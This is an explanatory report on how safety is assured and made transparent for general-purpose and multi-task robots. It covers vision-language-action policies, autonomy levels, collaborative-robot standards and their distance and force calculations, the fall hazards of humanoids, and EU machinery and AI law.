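# Transparency and safety assurance for general-purpose and multi-task robots

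## What is a general-purpose robot, and what would count as showing that it is safe?

A general-purpose robot takes an instruction and sensor data and can attempt many tasks, including some that nobody specifically programmed. It may be a pair of arms on a bench, a wheeled base with arms (a mobile manipulator) or a humanoid. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) defines a "generalist robot" in nearly the same way and gives the example of a machine that cooks, cleans and does repairs in a home. A multi-task robot is any robot that performs several distinct tasks with the same body and software, whether or not the list of tasks is open-ended. For example, a warehouse machine with five programmed jobs is multi-task but not general-purpose.

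### From the fenced arm to the general-purpose robot

The classic industrial robot is an arm bolted to the floor behind a fence. Much of its safety comes from the fence, which keeps people away while the arm moves. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review of robot capabilities for the research group Epoch AI, gives the example of an arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. Engineers program such an arm for one job in a controlled setting, and most industrial robots in use still follow a script or a human operator.

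Collaborative robots, or cobots, work beside people without a fence between them. J. Edward Colgate and Michael Peshkin of Northwestern University invented the cobot in 1996, after General Motors began looking for robot-like equipment safe enough to work beside people. Their first machines had no motive power, so a worker pushed the load while the cobot steered it. Later cobots have motors, and makers keep them safe largely through limits on force, speed and distance. Safety also depends on how the robot is used. An arm that is probably harmless when sorting foam chips can injure someone when fitted with a cutting tool. Safety engineers therefore assess a collaborative application, meaning one use of a robot in which people and the moving robot share a workspace.

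General-purpose robots grew mostly out of machine learning. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 438 articles, traces this development from about 2018. At first, ready-made language and vision models helped robots recognise objects or interpret requests, while hand-engineered programs still determined how the robots moved. From about 2022, researchers trained single networks, called vision-language-action models (VLAs), to take camera images and a written or spoken instruction and output the robot's movements. Roboticists call the program that turns what a robot senses into movements its policy, and in these robots the VLA is the policy. The user now chooses the task, in ordinary words, long after the robot has left the factory.

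### How an instruction becomes a movement

Suppose someone tells such a robot to clear the table. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLA from Physical Intelligence whose training data include this job, called "bussing" in restaurants, which means putting rubbish in a bin and dishes in a tub. The network takes in the instruction, the positions of the robot's joints, and images from up to four cameras, with up to six past frames from each.

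A high-level policy with the same architecture first turns the instruction into the next small step, written as text, such as "pick up the plate". A person can also supply this text to coach the robot through an unfamiliar job. A separate image-generating model can then produce pictures of what the cameras should show once the step has succeeded, such as the gripper closed on the rim of the plate. It makes new pictures whenever the step changes, or after four seconds.

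A smaller part of the network, the "action expert", generates the movement commands. It starts from random numbers and refines them in five passes into a chunk of 50 successive commands, which simple controllers turn into motion at the joints. Most of the robots that Ai and colleagues used run at 50 commands a second, so a chunk covers one second. The robot executes only the first 15 or 25 commands before switching to a new chunk computed from newer images. It therefore starts two or three new chunks a second, and a movement can be based on images half a second old or older.

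An earlier model from the same company shows the division of labour more starkly. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, write the model's output as a product of two probabilities. With *i* for the instruction, *o* for what the robot senses, *s* for the step in text and *a* for the chunk of movements, it reads:

P(*a*, *s* | *o*, *i*) = P(*s* | *o*, *i*) × P(*a* | *o*, *s*)

The instruction appears only in the first factor. Once the model has turned "place the dishes in the sink" into "pick up the cup", the original words no longer affect how the arm moves (π0.7 uses both texts as input). A person can read this intermediate text and correct it if necessary, but there is little else between it and the motors that a person can check this way. Black and colleagues sent the network's commands to the joints with no separate trajectory planning or collision detection. They tested the robot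 in three real homes that were not in the training data, and it put away dishes, laundry and other household items in all three.

Instructions do affect what these robots do. Ai and colleagues also gave the robot the reverse task, putting dishes in the bin and rubbish in the tub, which went against the pattern in its training data. π0.7 followed the instruction much better than its predecessors had. This ability to follow instructions is a large part of what makes the robot useful, but it also means that the robot may do roughly as wide a range of things as people may ask of it.

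### Levels of autonomy

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines autonomy as a robot's capacity to perceive its environment and pursue its objectives without direct outside guidance, particularly from human operators. In practice, autonomy is a matter of degree and depends on how much the robot decides and does without a person choosing or approving each step. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) extends the levels of autonomy used for self-driving cars to all artificial agents.

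| Level | What it means | Mirsky's example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | No autonomy | A factory arm that repeats fixed motions even if the part is missing |
| L1 | Supports what a person does | A grammar checker that suggests corrections |
| L2 | Autonomous on well-defined sub-tasks | A robot vacuum that needs help with new obstacles |
| L3 | Autonomous in some conditions, and hands back control in others | A surgical robot that sutures, and calls the surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding |
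| L4 | Continuous autonomy within constraints, with human override | A warehouse robot inside a fenced facility |
| L5 | Full autonomy in all conditions | A "digital agronomist" that runs planting and harvesting |

The scale works well enough for a machine with one job, but not for a machine with several, because its level can differ from job to job. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers by itself, but Rivière and Denain note that an employee has to bring it to the right spot. Stretch is therefore roughly L4 for unloading and L0 for getting there, and an average rating of L2 would not describe either task.

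Household humanoids raise the same problem more sharply, since many of them rely on teleoperation, or remote control by a person. Crowe (2025), in *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X’s NEO humanoid*, saw a major gap between what NEO, 1X's home robot, could do and the autonomous product the company was promising for 2026. In October 2026 NEO was on sale for about $20,000 and still worked under an operator in a virtual-reality headset, according to *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра. If software takes over the chores one at a time, a robot may fetch a cup autonomously and load the dishwasher under remote control on the same afternoon. The two modes can also fail for different reasons, since a remote operator may have a poor view or a slow connection, whereas the software may encounter a kind of glass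 that its training never covered.

Several authors have therefore stopped using a single number to rate a robot's autonomy. *Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making* treats autonomy as relative to a task, so an agent can depend on someone for one task and be autonomous in others. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends describing four things separately for clinical robots: what the robot can sense, plan or execute; what its AI can recommend; how far the work proceeds without continuous input; and who sets goals and remains accountable. *ARC* (2026), a proposed compliance scheme, keeps a scale (A0 to A5) but caps the level according to the kind of human contact that a class of tasks requires. Physical assistance to a person can go no higher than A2 (supervised task autonomy) and requires live supervision. The scheme offers no route to approval for A5 (open autonomy), on the ground that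 the available evidence cannot support one. An honest description of a general-purpose robot seems to need at least a separate level for each task.

### Transparency for four audiences

*Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots* points out that the more autonomous a robot is, the longer people can leave it alone. Fewer people are then watching when something goes wrong, so people rely more on what they can find out by other means. Transparency is the extent to which people can find out what a robot will do, why it acted and how its makers tested it. It means different things to four audiences.

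A user in the room wants to know what the robot is about to do. For this, Sinha and colleagues discuss legibility (motion that lets an onlooker tell the goal early), predictability (motion that matches what an onlooker who knows the goal expects), and explanations in words. An engineer fixing a fault wants to know which processes inside the robot's neural network produced a movement. Sinha and colleagues call research on these internal processes nascent.

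An accident investigator usually has to rely on the stored record: the camera images, the step in text, the commands sent to the joints, the software version, and whether a remote operator had control at the time. The public and the regulator need facts about a product as a whole, such as the conditions of testing and how often the robot failed. At present they often lack a more basic fact, which is whether the robot in a video was acting by itself. On 28 October 2026 Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) listed ten videos from six robot makers and recorded whether the video or the maker's page stated this. Three did, all from Figure, one was partly labelled, five gave no statement, and one was not checked. The count is small and comes from a little-known website, and a label does not prove what the robot did, but anyone can repeat the exercise.

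Making a robot transparent to one audience does not make it transparent to the others. If the robot displays "pick up the plate" on a screen, this helps the user, but the engineer cannot tell from it why the gripper slipped, and the investigator can use the text only if someone saved it.

### Hazard, risk and the safety case

The vocabulary of safety engineering is older than learned robots, and one household example can illustrate it. In this example, a wheeled robot with two arms and a VLA works in a flat where two parents live with a one-year-old. One parent tells the robot to clear the table.

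A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as the carving knife in the gripper, the tumbler near the table's edge, or the arm that swings at the height of the child's head. Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity, so the knife may be a greater risk than the tumbler even if the robot drops tumblers far more often than it brings a knife near anyone.

Some hazards have little to do with force or geometry. Sinha and colleagues mention a robot that hands an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old. The child may choke, even though the robot moves gently and does what a helpful person might do with leftovers. This is a semantic hazard, a danger that depends on what things are and mean.

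The blueberry example also shows how safety differs from reliability. Reliability concerns whether the task gets done, and safety whether anyone gets hurt. A robot that clears every plate but hands over the blueberry is reliable but unsafe. One that lifts a single plate, loses track and stands still for the rest of the evening is unreliable but safe, provided it has put the knife down. Many failures by real robots are harmless. Rivière and Denain put average reliability at around 52% on a set of hard tasks that Physical Intelligence attempted before π0.7. One of those tasks was turning a key in a lock, and missing the lock injures nobody. Other failures, such as dropping a pan of hot oil, are also unsafe.

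Most published scores measure reliability. Black and colleagues graded their robot roughly by the percentage of steps it completed, so putting half the dishes in the sink earned about 50%. This score doesn't measure how close an arm came to someone's face. The prompts for π0.7 include the setting "Mistake: false", where a "mistake" in the training data is an error such as a failed grasp or the wrong subtask, though a newcomer could easily take the setting for a safety instruction. Rivière and Denain report reliability above 99% for warehouse robots that pick and unload goods, but the empty zone around Amazon's picking arm Vulcan, rather than its reliability, protects people, and the flat has no such zone.

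A safety function can protect the child instead. This is a part of the control system whose failure would directly raise the risk of injury. For example, a scanner might halt the arms when a person comes within a set distance. If the robot has no scanner and relies only on the network's training to keep its arms away from the child, the network performs the safety function, and somebody has to show how often it fails.

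Any such demonstration holds only for stated conditions. The operational design domain (ODD), a term familiar from self-driving cars, is the set of conditions, places and tasks in which a system's designers intend it to work safely. For this robot, it might specify level floors, good light, ordinary crockery and no lit candles. A car's ODD mainly covers roads, speeds and weather because the task is always driving, but the robot's must also cover tasks, and the parents can think of new ones every day.

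Safety assurance uses analysis, testing and inspection to justify confidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety case presents the result as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for that use in that environment. No robot that handles knives is free of risk, so someone has to decide how much risk is tolerable. For clearing the table, the safety case would have to identify the hazards, explain what controls each of them, and give evidence that the controls work with this family in this flat. Neither a video of a clean table nor a 99% success rate would do this. The same robot will also accept an instruction to warm the child's milk, and even a good safety case for clearing the table would not cover that task, because evidence about plates and knives has no bearing on scalding.

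## How are collaborative robots kept safe today, and why does that depend on a fixed task?

Factories avoid the problem in the milk example by keeping the robot's job fixed. An integrator, the company that turns a robot arm into a working installation, assesses one use of the robot and then changes as little as possible. The main rules are in ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots (revised in 2025), and ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification with numerical limits for robots that share a space with people.

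### Assessing one application

A risk assessment starts from a description of the job: the robot, its tool, the parts it handles, the layout, and the people who come near. The integrator identifies the job's hazards, estimates the risk from each, adds protective measures, and assesses the remaining risk. Many hazards are impacts, in which the arm or a workpiece hits someone, or trapping, in which the arm pins someone against a wall or a machine. Gleirscher, Johnson and colleagues (2020) point out in *Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots* that the process, the tool or the load is often a greater threat than the robot itself.

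A safety analysis can begin without a particular job in mind, but the result is vague. In *Considering human/machine interactions*, guidance from the University of York, Lesage analysed a generic cobot that takes a part from a worker. One danger was that the cobot lets go of the part too early, perhaps because the part is heavy, slippery or an awkward shape. Lesage found the method well suited to cobots, but the causes it identified lacked precision without a definition of the process. For example, an analyst can't judge whether a part is too slippery for a gripper without knowing what the part is.

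Safety depends on the layout as much as on the parts. *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* compares three ways of setting up the same fastening job on an aircraft fuselage, one of them behind a fence, and treats the risk assessment as specific to each implementation.

This is why the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 no longer uses the term "collaborative robot". Packaging News' *What's in a name* quotes the new wording: "Only the application can be developed, verified, and validated as a collaborative application." Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) explain in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* that the change came from a worry that people who think a cobot is safe by design may not bother with adequate controls. The term was also misleading about other robots, because any robot can work in a collaborative application if it has the right external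 equipment, such as a laser scanner, as a member of the standards committee points out in ELE Times.

### Stopping before contact

ISO/TS 15066 describes four ways for a person and a robot to share a space. In a safety-rated monitored stop, the robot halts with its power on when someone enters the shared area, and the control system checks that it does not move. In hand guiding, the robot moves only as a person leads it. The other two let the robot move by itself near people. Speed and separation monitoring stops the robot before anyone can reach it, while power and force limiting allows only mild contact.

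For speed and separation monitoring, the integrator has to work out how far away a person must be when the robot starts to stop. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, set out the formula from ISO/TS 15066, which in words is:

protective distance = person's travel + robot's travel before reacting + robot's stopping distance + allowances

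The person keeps walking during both the reaction time and the stopping time. The robot travels at full speed until it reacts, then slows down. The allowances cover how far a hand can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it, as well as errors in measuring where the person and the robot are.

Suppose the person walks at 1.6 m/s, the usual worst-case figure, and the robot moves at 1.0 m/s and needs 0.1 s to react. If the robot brakes at a constant rate, its stopping distance is half its speed times its stopping time. The table gives the results for stopping times of 0.3 s and 1.0 s.

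| Part of the distance | Stops in 0.3 s | Stops in 1.0 s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m | 1.6 × 1.1 = 1.76 m |
| Robot's travel before reacting | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
| Robot's stopping distance | ½ × 1.0 × 0.3 = 0.15 m | ½ × 1.0 × 1.0 = 0.50 m |
| Allowances | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Protective distance | 1.09 m | 2.56 m |

Most of the distance allows for the person walking, so a slower stop requires more distance even if the robot hardly moves. Stopping time depends on speed and load, so the integrator has to know the heaviest thing the arm will carry. In the flat from the earlier example, a distance of 1.09 m would halt the robot whenever a parent stood at the table, and a distance of 2.56 m would halt it whenever anybody was in a small kitchen.

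Factories face a milder version of this trade-off. A large protective field allows the robot to move fast, but people who are only passing by trigger it. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, recorded where people stood around two working cells over several shifts. For one cell they proposed cutting the protective distance from 1.744 m to 1.435 m, and productivity across the two cells rose by 9% on average. The study covered only two cells, and its method relies on people using the same spot in much the same way from week to week. The traffic around the two cells also differed so much that the best field for one did not seem to suit the other.

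### Limiting the force of contact

Power and force limiting needs a speed at which a collision is tolerable. Zanella and colleagues derive it from a simple model, in which the robot is a mass *m*_R, the body part it hits is a mass *m*_H at rest, and the tissue between them is a spring of stiffness *k*. At the moment of greatest compression the two masses move at the same speed, and the spring has absorbed an energy of ½*μv*², where *v* is the robot's speed before impact and *μ* combines the masses:

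1/*μ* = 1/*m*_R + 1/*m*_H

A spring that pushes back with force *F* holds an energy of *F*²/2*k*. Setting the two energies equal at the largest tolerable force, *F*_max, gives the speed limit:

*v*_max = *F*_max / √(*μk*)

A heavier robot or a stiffer body part lowers the permitted speed, and a higher tolerable force raises it. ISO/TS 15066 calculates the robot's mass as the load plus half the mass of the moving parts. The force and pressure limits come largely from a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when it began to hurt. The specification allows at least twice as much force and pressure for contacts shorter than half a second. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 adopts these limits unchanged.

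*Safe physical HRI* (2019) calculates the speed limit for an arm that hits a person's chest. The arm's moving parts weigh 23.9 kg and it carries nothing, so *m*_R is about 12 kg. With 40 kg for the chest, *μ* is 9.2 kg. The stiffness is 25,000 N/m, and the pressure limit over a contact area of 1 cm² gives a force of 240 N. The resulting speed limit is 0.50 m/s. The limit is much lower for a trapped hand, because the hand cannot recoil and the stricter limit for lasting contact applies. For this case, *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives 0.13 m/s for the UR10e and 0.16 m/s for the KUKA iiwa, two common arms.

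*Safe physical HRI* notes that ISO/TS 15066 permits no contact with the head that carries any energy, so there is no permitted contact speed for the head. In the flat, that would rule out even slow contact with the child's head. The pain measurements also came from adults, so they would be a poor basis for a limit meant to protect a child.

Suppose someone swaps the soft gripper for a knife and changes nothing else. The tolerable force is the pressure limit times the contact area. If 1 cm of the blade touches the chest and its edge is 0.1 mm wide, the contact area falls from 1 cm² to 0.01 cm². The permitted force then drops from 240 N to 2.4 N, and the permitted speed from 0.50 m/s to 0.005 m/s.

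Even 5 mm/s can't be assumed safe with a knife, because the ISO limits describe when a blunt object starts to hurt, not when a sharp one cuts. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, cite experiments on trapped tissue in which the ISO limits were too high to prevent skin damage from sharp or edged objects. The assessment therefore no longer supports any speed, even though the arm, its software and its path are the same as before.

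Researchers have begun to collect the missing data. Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects*, dropped wedges, pointed edges and thin sheets on pig claws in 351 tests and on chicken drumsticks in 117 to find which combinations of mass and speed cut skin or broke bone. *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* (2024) used pig feet in place of hands that were free to recoil, and found that cuts and bone injuries were unlikely below 0.5 m/s at the masses typical of light robots. These results are early, and the substitutes are imperfect. Slaughterhouses heat-treat pig skin, which toughens it, so a speed that leaves a pig's claw unmarked might still cut a person.

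A robot can work with a knife near people if the job is narrow enough. *Safely and autonomously cutting meat with a collaborative robot arm* describes an arm that may move only within a region above the cutting board, with limits on its joint speed and torque. That solution depends on the meat always being on the board.

### How often a safety function may fail

Both kinds of protection depend on equipment that can break. If a scanner stops detecting people or a brake fails to engage, the planned distance no longer protects them. ISO 13849, the standard for safety-related parts of machine controls, grades safety functions into performance levels from a to e. Each level covers a range of probabilities, per hour, of a dangerous failure, meaning one that leaves the function unable to protect. Level d covers probabilities from one in ten million to one in a million per hour.

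A safety function at the upper bound of level d fails dangerously about once in a million hours, or 114 years of continuous running. A fleet of 10,000 robots that each work 2,000 hours a year runs 20 million hours a year, so it would have about 20 such failures annually. Each failure would hurt someone only if a person needed the protection before anybody noticed the fault.

ISO 10218 requires level d for the typical high-risk safety functions of industrial robots, according to the IEEE Humanoid Study Group's report, *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025). Engineers can calculate the level for a scanner and a brake because they know roughly how often the components fail, and they can add a second channel that takes over if the first one breaks. The calculation helps little when a VLA misjudges an unfamiliar scene, because no component has failed. Meeting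 level d also doesn't ensure that the integrator chose the right distance. A scanner that works perfectly will still stop the arm too late if the arm is carrying twice the load the integrator assumed.

### When the task changes

Nearly every number in these formulas depends on the task. The load affects both the robot's mass and its stopping time, and the tool determines the contact area. The furniture affects whether a hand can get trapped, and who is in the room affects which parts of the body are within reach. In a factory, the integrator settles all this before the robot starts work. With a general-purpose robot, a single instruction from the user, such as "now slice the bread", can change most of it.

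A multi-task robot is much easier to keep safe when its list of jobs is short and closed than when the list is open. Each job on a closed list can have its own assessment, provided that the robot reliably selects the right one. Bajrami and colleagues note that mobile manipulators commonly switch between sets of protective fields as they move from one workstation to another.

One solution would be to always assume the worst case. Integrators already do this for individual workplaces. According to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, they typically run the robot at one constant speed that suits the most restrictive collision possible there. In a home, the possible collisions would include a trapped hand. At 0.13 m/s, the arm would take almost eight seconds to reach across a metre of table, and this speed limit would still not cover contact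 with the child's head or the carving knife.

Software can recover some of the lost speed. Thumm and colleagues built a shield that calculates, in every control cycle, where the person and the arm could reach and whether a contact could trap the person. If the arm would carry too much energy for that kind of contact, the shield brakes it. The robot no longer needs a fixed path, and it can move faster in the open, where studies have found tolerable forces up to 20 times higher than for trapped contact. But the shield needs the person's position within a known error, which the team got from a motion-tracking system. It also needs an energy limit for the shape of whatever might hit the person, and that shape changes when the robot picks up something new. The shield is related to the safety filter, a component that changes a proposed movement as little as possible to keep a stated condition true.

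The remaining option is to reassess each new job, and integrators already find assessment slow. Bajrami and colleagues cite a 2025 study of German system integrators in which 43.8% of reported implementation problems related directly to the risk assessment, which respondents considered time-consuming and largely subjective. In the same study, 75% reported that safety standards limit the performance of collaborative robots, and they named ISO/TS 15066 most often. In Fraunhofer IPA's *Robot Safety in Industry 4.0* (2025), a survey and interview study of 203 industry experts across Europe, experts at large companies put safety compliance at more than 20% of the engineering effort for robots without fences. Of the participants with experience of risk assessment, 53% found current safety technology inadequate for such robots.

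These percentages need some caution because Fraunhofer IPA, a German research institute that develops risk-assessment tools, took part in both studies, and integrators have an interest in looser limits. But other evidence supports the complaint about subjectivity. *ISO/TS 15066* (2022) finds four ways to interpret the specification for a contact that traps a person but lasts only an instant, so two competent assessors could approve different speeds for the same robot.

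Companies' actions may be more informative than their survey answers. Bajrami and colleagues could not recruit any test customers beyond their two partners, partly because of data protection concerns. The partners were reluctant to alter a safety concept that had passed its acceptance test, since any modification requires a new risk assessment. Kirschner and colleagues report that whenever an application's parameters change, engineers must measure forces and pressures again with costly test devices, and the production line stands idle for long periods. If a factory hesitates to repeat the safety assessment once for a 9% gain, nobody will repeat it several times a day in a kitchen.

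### When cutting the power makes the robot fall

As a last resort, a fixed arm can lock its joints with brakes and shut off its power, and its base will hold it up. A wheeled robot with a wide enough base can usually do the same. Dynamically stable robots, including most two-legged humanoids, cannot, because they must keep moving their joints under power to stay upright.

The IEEE Humanoid Study Group devoted a large part of its report to this problem. Prather, Keller and their co-authors conclude that a humanoid is not necessarily in a safe state when all its joints are braked and its power is off, and that engineers must generally assume a locked pose is unstable. An emergency stop that cuts the power can therefore create a new danger when someone is already too close. This makes it hard for a humanoid to meet the usual requirement that a stop introduce no new hazards.

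A falling humanoid is a considerable danger to people nearby. By the group's figures, current humanoids average 163 cm in height and 66 kg in weight. If the centre of mass of such a robot drops by 0.7 m, the fall releases about 450 joules, while the tissue in the chest example above reaches its limit at about 1.2 joules. Only part of the fall's energy would go into a person underneath, but force limits on the arms clearly do not address this danger. The protective distance does not address it either, because the formula has no term for a robot that stops and then topples. A robot of average height that falls flat can reach more than 1.5 m from its feet, well beyond the 1.09 m in the first calculation.

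The alternative is a controlled stop, in which the robot steps, crouches or swings its arms to regain its balance before it comes to rest. These movements can hit someone. They also make balance control part of the safety system, and Prather and Keller explain that performance levels are poorly suited to it. A rate of failures per hour does not describe the risk well, because whether a robot stays upright depends on its posture, the floor, the load and the push it has just received. The robot can fall even when every component works as designed. Developers of self-driving cars had the same problem and adopted a separate standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that arise without a malfunction.

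Existing robot standards offer little help with balance because most implicitly assume that the base is fixed or stable without active balancing. The group found one exception, the American standard R15.08-1 for industrial mobile robots. It does not exclude legged machines, but it covers only tipping caused by a load that is too heavy or too far out. As of September 2025, there were no test methods for validating a balance safety function. The group proposed tests in which the robot stands on a slope while someone pushes it, carries loads of different weights, or recovers after a deliberate fall. An ISO working group had started work on a dedicated safety standard, ISO 25785-1.

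The group bases its case on engineering analysis and gives no count of people injured by falling humanoids. It recommends gaining more experience with humanoids around people while the standards are being developed, and does not ask for a ban. Integrators still seem wary. When Fraunhofer IPA asked 97 participants whether they could use humanoids safely in their facilities, 13% expected no additional challenges, 54% expected some and 33% were not sure.

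### The case for keeping these methods

A scanner wired to the brakes stops the arm when a person comes too close, whether the network controlling the robot misread the instruction, mistook a hand for a plate or was working perfectly. This independence is valuable when nobody can fully inspect the network, and it is a reason to keep the old safety functions underneath the new software.

The methods are also transparent in a way that a VLA is not. An inspector can check a protective distance with a tape measure and a contact force with a gauge. Bajrami and colleagues say one advantage of their simple rule for slowing the robot is that a safety assessor can follow it. Despite their doubts about balance, Prather and Keller describe the performance-level approach as deeply understood for relatively simple functions, and no other protection against collision has a comparable record.

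The pain thresholds are cautious limits, since blunt pressure starts to hurt before it injures, but not every simplification built on them is cautious. Zanella and colleagues warn that the rule of taking half the robot's moving mass is often too strict, yet in some arm positions it underestimates the mass and permits too high a speed. Thumm and colleagues object to the standard's reduced-speed mode, which treats contact below 0.25 m/s as safe, because a heavy robot can exceed the force limits even at that speed.

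In the flat, a scanner that stops the arms when the child comes near would help protect the child from being hit, and an engineer could state how often it is likely to fail. But the robot would spend much of the evening standing still. A robot that limited its force instead could keep working beside the family, though a limit on contact force would not stop it from handing over the blueberry.

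## What do laws and standards require of a general-purpose robot?

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, so whether anyone must prove a robot safe before selling it depends on the country. The European Union requires the maker to do so. The United States relies mostly on voluntary standards and on employers, and China has begun planning compulsory standards for humanoids.

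### What a maker must show in Europe

The main European law is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. Before selling a robot, the maker must assess its risks, design it to meet essential health and safety requirements, and document how it meets them. The maker then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the robot. National authorities can ask for the documents for at least ten years afterwards. They can also ask for the source code or "programming logic" if they need it to check compliance. The Regulation defines source code as software in a programming language that people can understand, which fits the program in a safety scanner but hardly fits the numerical weights of a VLA.

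The risk assessment starts from the robot's intended use and any misuse that may result from predictable human behaviour. This is awkward for a general-purpose robot because the law is written for machines with a single use. It defines machinery as linked parts "joined together for a specific application". An arm that cannot yet perform a specific application is only "partly completed machinery", and the integrator takes on the manufacturer's duties.

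A machine with "self-evolving behaviour", a term discussed below, must also have a control system that keeps it within "its defined task and movement space". A strict reading would require the maker of the household robot to list its tasks in advance and block all others. But the text does not specify how narrow a task must be, so a maker might try to define it as "household chores".

Where relevant, the same machines must tell their operators what they are going to do and why. The steps that a model like π0.7 writes out would show what the robot is going to do, but not why. Operators are the people who install, run, clean or repair the machine, so the robot would have to tell the parents in the flat but not the child.

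The Regulation may not cover home robots. It excludes household appliances for domestic use that already fall under EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment, but it does not define "household appliance". If a home robot counts as one, the requirements described here would apply only to robots intended for other places, such as factories and care homes.

### When an outside body must check the robot

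Most makers of machinery assess their own products. For six categories, they must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to do such checks. Two of the six cover systems that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", use machine learning and ensure a safety function. One is for safety components sold separately, and the other is for systems built into a machine. For a built-in system, the notified body examines that system but not the rest of the robot.

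A maker can therefore usually avoid outside assessment by keeping the learned policy out of the safety functions. The table applies the rule to four versions of the household robot, assuming the Regulation covers it.

| What protects people from the arms | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| A conventional scanner and brakes, with no protective role for the policy | The maker |
| A camera system that detects people and goes on learning in the flat | A notified body, for that system only |
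| The same camera system, with its learning finished before sale | Unclear |
| Only the policy's training | A notified body if the policy goes on learning, otherwise unclear |

The Regulation defines a safety function by what it does, so the maker can't decide whether the policy performs one by choosing a label. Suppose the maker fits a scanner but relies on the policy's training to stop the robot from handing a blueberry to the child. The policy then seems to perform a safety function, since no scanner can do that job. Even a policy with no protective role has to meet the general requirement that errors in the control logic must not lead to hazardous situations, but in that case the maker judges whether it does.

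The unclear cases depend on the meaning of "self-evolving". Cristal Standards (2025), a vendor's blog, notes that the Regulation never defines the term and that most machine-learning models in use adapt only during training, before deployment. It expects the term to cover more than many engineers assume. A narrower reading fits some of the Regulation's wording, which mentions an "intended evolution" of the machine after sale and a "learning phase" in which its settings might change. On that reading, a VLA that arrives in the flat with fixed weights would need no outside check, even if it were the only thing keeping the arms away from the child. That would be odd, because fixing the weights does not make a network much easier to inspect.

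The maker of a humanoid that balances on two legs may assess it without a notified body, even while no standard for such robots exists, because robots are on neither of the Regulation's lists of risky products. The rule is stricter for products on the second list, such as portable chainsaws for woodworking. Their makers may assess their own products only if they follow a harmonised standard (a European standard that the EU has officially recognised for this purpose) that covers all the relevant requirements. Otherwise they need a notified body.

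The European Commission can add products to the compulsory list if it finds a serious inherent risk and at least one further condition, such as missing harmonised standards or uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology. Humanoids seem to meet both of those further conditions. It is harder to establish whether they present a serious inherent risk, because the Commission must consider accident data for at least the previous four years, and very few humanoids have worked near people for that long.

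### What the robot must record

The Machinery Regulation requires two kinds of log. The first covers interventions in the machine and the versions of safety software uploaded after the sale, and it must remain available for five years after each upload. The second, required only for self-evolving machines, covers the safety-related decisions of software that ensures a safety function, and its data must be kept for one year. Both logs are only for letting a national authority check compliance after a reasoned request. The Regulation does not give an injured person the right to see them.

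The design that is easiest to certify keeps the policy out of the safety functions, but it may also leave the least compulsory evidence about the policy, which is the hardest part of the robot to understand. If a conventional scanner protects the family, the compulsory log covers the scanner's software. These logging rules do not require the maker to save the camera images, the written step or the joint commands that led to the blueberry.

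The rules for updates are also light. Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" takes on the manufacturer's duties and has to assess the robot again. But the definition covers only changes that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, so a planned update seems to fall outside it, even one that replaces the robot's whole control policy. The manufacturer must still keep its products in conformity. A hospital would legally become the manufacturer if it changed its robot in a way the manufacturer had not foreseen or planned and the robot needed new guards as a result, but parents who made the same change for their own use would not.

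### The AI Act and liability

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets strict rules for "high-risk" systems on matters such as training data, cybersecurity and quality management. Until July 2026, these rules were due to apply directly to AI that performs safety functions in machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, then moved machinery to a part of the Act where only a few provisions apply. The guide *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* explains that the Commission must instead add the high-risk requirements to the Machinery Regulation, including those on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents.

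Ståhl and Romani (2026), writing for the European Trade Union Confederation in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, say the Commission has until August 2028 to do this. They describe the interval as a limbo in which machinery has no equivalent AI rules. That slightly overstates the gap, because the Machinery Regulation's clauses on logs and defined tasks apply from January 2027. But its essential requirements include nothing comparable on the quality of training data, which matters a great deal for a robot whose behaviour comes from data.

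Other high-risk rules now take effect on two dates. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, they apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of what people use them for, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The earlier date can still matter for robots. For example, a care robot that tries to read residents' emotions could be high-risk because of that use, regardless of the safeguards that protect people from its arms.

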